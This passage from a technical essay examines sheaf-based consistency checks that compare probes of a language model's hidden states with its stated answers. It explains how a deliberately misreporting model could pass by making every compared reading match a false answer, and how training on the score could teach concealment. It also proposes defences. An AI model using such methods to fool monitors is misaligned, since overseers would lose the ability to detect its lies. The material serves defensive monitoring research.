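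Updates to the serving software can also break a check. Khatri's tool reads undocumented parts of vLLM, so each release of the tool supports only a narrow range of vLLM versions. In some models, vLLM delays adding a layer's output to the residual stream. A program that reads only the first value from the layer would get the perceptron's contribution instead of the hidden state, and would send the wrong data to every probe without raising an error. Khatri's tool therefore adds that contribution to the residual stream and stops if it finds an unfamiliar format.

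Reviewing alarms could cost more than everything else. In the earlier example, a check flagged 585 of 10,000 answers. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take 19.5 hours. A service that produced a million answers a day would need about 240 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* notes that its cost figures leave out human review and the cost of blocking actions unnecessarily.

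### Every answer or an audit

Cost alone would allow the simplest versions to run on every answer:

| Version | Extra model computation | Practical use |
|---|---|---|
| Three probes, logit margin and stated answer | Less than 0.001% | Every answer |
| Compressed hidden states from all layers | About 0.4% of the pass for each token checked | Every answer |
| One short yes/no question after a long reply | About 2% | Every answer, if the delay is acceptable |
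| Ten rewordings, each answered from the start | About 1,000% | Audits and flagged answers |
| Jacobian-based score | Total of 2–15 forward passes, by estimate | Research, once someone corrects the formula |
| Harmonic mass | 60 forward passes per model | Once per model |
| Cohomology and $\lambda$, with fixed maps | None | Once per design |

A builder could also use the probes to choose which answers get the rewording check, which takes more computation. If the probes flagged 585 of 10,000 answers and the model then answered ten rewordings of each flagged question, total computation would rise by about 59%. Rewording every question would raise it by 1,000%. The second check would not cover conflicts that the probes missed, so an audit should also include a random sample of unflagged answers.

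## How a model could pass the check while still misreporting

A sheaf score measures how consistent readings are with each other, and false readings can be perfectly consistent. In the Canberra example, the probes read 0.9 and 0.8 while the output gives 0.1, which is a clear conflict. If all three were 0.1, the model would still answer "No", but the check would flag nothing.

### Why a false answer can score zero

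The disagreement energy $\|\delta x\|^2$ is zero whenever the readings $x$ form a global section, whether or not they are true. Hansen and Ghrist (2020), in *Opinion Dynamics on Discourse Sheaves*, use sheaves to model discussions in social networks. They note that if the graph is connected and every map is the identity, the global sections are the assignments that give every node the same number. The energy is therefore zero whether every reading is 0.1 or every reading is 0.9.

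The limit also applies to readings that conflict. Adding a global section $s$ to any set of readings leaves every difference unchanged:

$$\delta(x + s) = \delta x + \delta s = \delta x.$$

For example, lowering all three of the original readings by 0.1 gives 0.8, 0.7 and 0, and the energy is still 1.14. The consistency radius and the filtration can't detect the shift either, because they depend on the same differences.

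Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved a similar limit for contrast-consistent search, the method that trains a probe without labels. A probe can reach exactly zero loss by tracking any yes/no property of a question, even one unrelated to truth, such as whether the question has an even number of words. It only has to give the "Yes" statement a probability of 1 when the question has the property and 0 when it doesn't, and give the "No" statement the opposite.

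This also happened in practice when the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. In a 70-billion-parameter model, label-free methods did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Many of the probes identified the added word perfectly instead. Training probes on labelled statements fits their readings to the truth on those statements, but the sheaf does nothing to keep the readings accurate on new ones.

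### How many readings have to change

Suppose a connected graph has $n$ nodes and identity maps, every honest reading is exactly $t$, and a model replaces $k$ of the readings with other values.

If $k$ is less than $n$, some disagreement remains. Zero disagreement would require all the readings to be equal. At least one node still reads $t$, so every reading would have to be $t$, but the model changed $k$ of the readings.

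Working out which nodes the model changed is harder. If $k$ is less than $n/2$, more than half of the nodes still read $t$, so a majority vote finds the true value. If $k$ is $n/2$ or more, the model can set all the changed nodes to the same false value $c$. The readings are then the same as if $c$ were true and the model had changed the other $n-k$ nodes to $t$, so no rule that uses only the readings can distinguish the two cases.

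The table shows this for five nodes, with every pair compared, a true reading of 0.9 and changed readings of 0.1.

| Readings changed | Disagreement energy | Majority reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | True |
| 1 | 2.56 | True |
| 2 | 3.84 | True |
| 3 | 3.84 | False |
| 4 | 2.56 | False |
| 5 | 0 | False |

The energy is the same whether two or three readings are changed, even though the majority is right when two are changed and wrong when three are.

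A check for concealed answers needs only one accurate probe that contradicts the stated answer to raise an alarm, because the builder already knows which node is the stated answer. But a reviewer who then relied on the majority of nodes to decide which answer was right could be misled.

### What noise takes away

Honest readings are never exactly equal, so a check has to tolerate some disagreement. Suppose every honest reading is within 0.05 of the true value. Two of them can differ by 0.1, so the check must allow that much to avoid false alarms. If it compares every pair and one reading stays honest, a changed reading can pass only if it is within 0.1 of the honest one, and therefore within 0.15 of the true value. If it compares only neighbours in a chain, each reading can be 0.1 further from the true value than the one before it, which is the problem of gradual change again.

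The stated answer counts as 0 or 1, so comparisons with it need a wider tolerance. If the check allows a difference of 0.5, a model that answers "No" (0) only has to lower a probe's reading from 0.9 to 0.5 to pass, which makes the internal evidence look undecided. A builder could flag firm answers with undecided probe readings, but honest guesses produce the same pattern.

A check that waits for repeated conflicts can also miss occasional misreporting. Park, Ivanov and colleagues designed the rule in *Sensor Attack Detection in the Presence of Transient Faults* to avoid rejecting sensors for brief faults, such as a GPS receiver losing its signal in a tunnel. If two sensors are each allowed one wrong reading in any three, the rule raises an alarm only when they conflict in all three. An attacker could therefore cause a conflict in two out of three readings without raising an alarm. The researchers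 left attacks that imitate brief faults for future work.

### What engineers know about compromised sensors

Engineers have studied the same limits in sensors that an attacker controls. In *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion*, Ivanov, Pajic and Lee treat each reading as an interval that should contain the true value. If at most $f$ of $n$ sensors are wrong, the true value must lie in at least $n-f$ of the intervals. Their method finds the lowest and highest points that lie in at least $n-f$ intervals, then discards any sensor whose interval falls entirely outside this range.

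Suppose each reading in the Canberra example has a margin of 0.1 and at most one is wrong. The two probes' intervals overlap between 0.8 and 0.9, so the method discards the output. If the late probe read 0.2 instead, its interval would overlap with the output's, and the method would discard the accurate middle probe. When half or more of the sensors may be wrong, the resulting range can be arbitrarily wide and may not contain the true value. Even when fewer than half may be wrong, an attacker can widen the range without detection by reporting a false interval that still touches it.

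Even when most sensors are honest, their readings may not be enough to identify the true state. In the identity-map example, any single honest reading gives the true value, but other systems need several readings to determine it. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) gives an example with five sensors, any two of which are enough to work out the system's state. Two false sensors can make the true state impossible to identify, even though the other three are honest.

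Bad-data detection in power grids has the closest match to the zero-score limit. A control centre estimates $q$ unknown quantities $x$ from $m$ meter readings $z$, using the approximation $z = Hx$. It checks for bad data by measuring the residual, the gap between the readings and those that the estimate predicts. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that adding $Hc$ to the readings, for any vector $c$, shifts the estimate by $c$ and leaves the residual unchanged. The added error satisfies the grid's equations, so it plays the same role as the global section $s$ above.

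They also proved that an attacker who controls more than $m-q$ meters can always construct such an error. A sheaf with identity maps on a connected graph has one unknown, the common value, so $q=1$ and the threshold is more than $m-1$ nodes, which means all of them. This agrees with the counting result.

Far fewer meters can be enough, because each unknown affects only some of the readings. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker usually needed to control only 10 to give one chosen quantity a specific false value. A sheaf with several numbers at each node can have the same weakness. If it has a nonzero global section that is zero at most nodes, the model only needs to change the other nodes to misreport without failing the check. A builder should work out the smallest number of nodes that any nonzero global section affects. The survey *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) notes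 that checking conditions of this kind takes a combinatorial search. The search is short for a sheaf with only a few nodes.

An attacker may not need the grid's exact equations. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, produced false readings from past data and general physical laws. A threshold meant to pass 95% of ordinary readings passed between 92.4% and 97.0% of the false ones, depending on the size of the change. Detection became easier when the attacker could alter fewer meters.

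### One training process behind every reading

The guarantees for sensors assume that an attacker controls only a limited number of them. *Sparsity in control problems* justifies this assumption on the grounds that the sensors are physically spread out and the attacker has limited resources. Neither reason applies to a language model. One training process sets all of its weights, and a single early change can alter every later reading, so falsifying five readings may take no more effort than falsifying one.

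Even without deception, a shared cause can make several probes wrong on the same answer. Suppose five probes are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five are wrong together on one answer in 100,000. If half of each probe's errors come from a cause that affects all five, they are wrong together on at least 5% of answers, or at least 5,000 times as often.

Sensor engineers have the same concern. In *Trust-Based Assured Sensor Fusion in Distributed Aerial Autonomy*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) simulated drones that share what they see, and considered an attacker who compromises several drones from the same manufacturer. They also describe how a report can travel around a network and be mistaken for new evidence when it comes back. Probes at several layers can likewise count one early mistake several times.

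Using different kinds of evidence should reduce the overlap. The answer to a reworded question in a fresh conversation is more independent than the output of a second probe one layer later, but both still depend on the same weights.

### Three kinds of pressure

How much these limits matter depends on what has shaped the model.

The check is most likely to catch misreporting in a model that is under no pressure to hide it. Such a model may state a false answer because of a misplaced cut-off or an instruction to lie, but nothing has pushed its hidden states to match that answer. The main risks are then inaccurate probes, shared errors and loose thresholds. Most of the evidence on conflicts between probes and stated answers comes from such models.

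Training can also reward low scores without anyone intending to teach concealment. A developer might add the disagreement energy to the training objective, hoping to make the model more honest. The energy can fall because the output moves towards the evidence, or because the probes' readings move towards the output. For the original Canberra readings, a step in the direction that reduces the energy fastest lowers the two probes' readings by 0.9 and 0.6 units for every 1.5 units it raises the output. Half of the total movement is therefore in the wrong direction. If another part of training keeps the output fixed by rewarding the answer "No", the energy can fall only if the probes' readings move.

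Hansen and Ghrist describe a version of this called "learning to lie". Two people hold opinions of −4 and +1 on the same subject and at first express them exactly. They then adjust only how they express them, which in the sheaf means changing the restriction maps. The maps settle at about −0.18 for the first person and 0.71 for the second. Both now express an opinion of about 0.71, so the disagreement is zero, although neither has changed their mind. In a language model, the weights between the original evidence and the place where a probe reads could adjust in a similar way.

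A builder can cause the same problem from the other side by refitting the restriction maps on answers that include lies.

The hardest case is a model that misreports deliberately. It would try to make every reading it expected the check to compare fit the false answer. The same weights produce all the readings, so the mathematics doesn't rule out the model changing all of them. If it did, the score would be zero, which means the check found no disagreement. Experiments have found that language models can learn to defeat monitors that read their hidden states, so a builder should not assume that internal readings stay reliable when a model is trying to evade the check.

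### Possible defences

Nobody appears to have tested any of the following defences on a sheaf score for a language model. The available evidence comes from simulated sensors, small mathematical examples and experiments on single probes.

Never training a model on the consistency score removes the most direct pressure on the readings and requires no extra computation. The rule also has to cover how developers choose which model to release. A developer who trains 20 versions and releases the one with the lowest score favours versions that pass the check, including any that pass while misreporting. Rewarding a model for answering reworded questions consistently has a similar effect on comparisons between those answers, since a consistently false answer earns the same reward as a consistently true one. The rule can't prevent deliberate hiding, and it stops developers from using the score to improve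 the model.

**Keeping some comparisons undisclosed.** If a model could predict which three layers the check reads, it would need to change only those three readings. Suppose instead that the builder picks three of 32 layers at random for each audit, and the model has made the readings false at 24 of them. The chance of picking at least one honest layer is

$$1 - \frac{24 \times 23 \times 22}{32 \times 31 \times 30} \approx 0.59.$$

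Keeping secret which layers the check reads does not help if the model has changed all 32 layers. Secrecy also becomes less effective if developers use the alarms to retrain the model, because the corrections carry information about what the check detects.

Ivanov and colleagues simulated robots with four speed sensors, one of which could be under attack. An attacker that had already seen the other readings could do more damage. When the least precise sensors reported first, the upper end of the estimated speed range crossed a safety limit in 17.42% of runs. This never happened when the most precise sensors reported first, because an attacker in control of one of them had to commit to a false reading early. With a random order it happened in 5.72% of runs, so unpredictability alone was not the best defence. Later layers of a language model can use what earlier layers computed, which gives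 them the same kind of advantage as an attacker that reports late. Xiao and Weng's results are another reason not to rely on secrecy, because their false readings passed even though the attacker did not know the details of the grid.

**Anchoring the network to a trusted reference.** The counting result changes if the graph includes a node that the model cannot alter. Suppose a reliable source confirms that Canberra is the capital, and the builder adds this as a fourth node with a fixed reading of 1. If the model's three readings are all 0.1, each differs from the reference by 0.9, and the energy is 2.43 instead of zero. With identity maps on a connected graph, one fixed value is enough because it leaves only one possible global section. A sheaf with a higher-dimensional $H^0$ requires at least as many trusted numbers as that dimension.

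*Relative Obstructions and Spectral Diagnostics for Sheaves on Cell Complexes* provides some of the mathematics for such an anchor. It compares a sheaf with a reference sheaf that has the same stalk everywhere and identity maps. Additional maps convert each node's data into the reference's form. The comparison is equivalent to adding a node and joining it to the whole network.

The Laplacian of the enlarged network contains information about the reference that the original sheaf's Laplacian lacks. The paper's example is a ring of eight nodes that each hold two numbers. One set of conversion maps passes both numbers to the reference, and another drops the second number. The original Laplacian is the same in both cases. The enlarged one has a zero eigenvalue only when the maps drop the second number, because an inconsistency in that number around the ring can't then be detected at the reference.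 Before taking any readings, a builder could use this test to find out what a reference would miss.

The paper's definition of agreement with the reference requires only that all the converted readings equal some common value, so three readings of 0.1 would pass even if 0.1 were wrong. Someone has to set the trusted value from outside the test. The paper also tests the method only on small rings and does not study how it scales.

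A source that can answer the question also makes most of the sheaf unnecessary, because the builder could compare the source's answer directly with the model's. Anchors seem more useful for spot checks. A builder could mix questions with known answers into ordinary use and check whether the probes still indicate the correct answer when the model states a false one. That would show whether the probes can be trusted on other questions, unless the model could recognise the test questions and treat them differently. The reference answers also have to be correct. Hallyburton and Pajic found that accurate prior information about which drones to trust was important in their simulations.

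Misreporting may be harder to hide when the model needs the correct information to do it convincingly. For example, to name a plausible wrong capital, a model has to avoid naming the right one. It must therefore keep the right answer in at least one hidden state, where a probe might find it. The power-grid simulations give this argument some indirect support, because false readings became easier to detect when the attacker had to leave more meters unaltered.

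A model may lose little by hiding a fact from the check. It needs the fact only until it has chosen its answer, so later layers may not contain it. It could also hold the fact in a form that the probes were not trained to read. A model that has learned to deny the fact may never retrieve it while lying, so the knowledge could stay in its weights, available for other questions, without appearing in any hidden state.

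In the closest test, Jayabahu's game, a suitably trained probe could still read the true value while the model lied. But the training did not reward the model for hiding that value from a probe. A stronger test would reward a model for combining false answers with low sheaf scores, on tasks where it needs the true answer later in the same reply. It would then look for the true answer with new probes that were not used in training.
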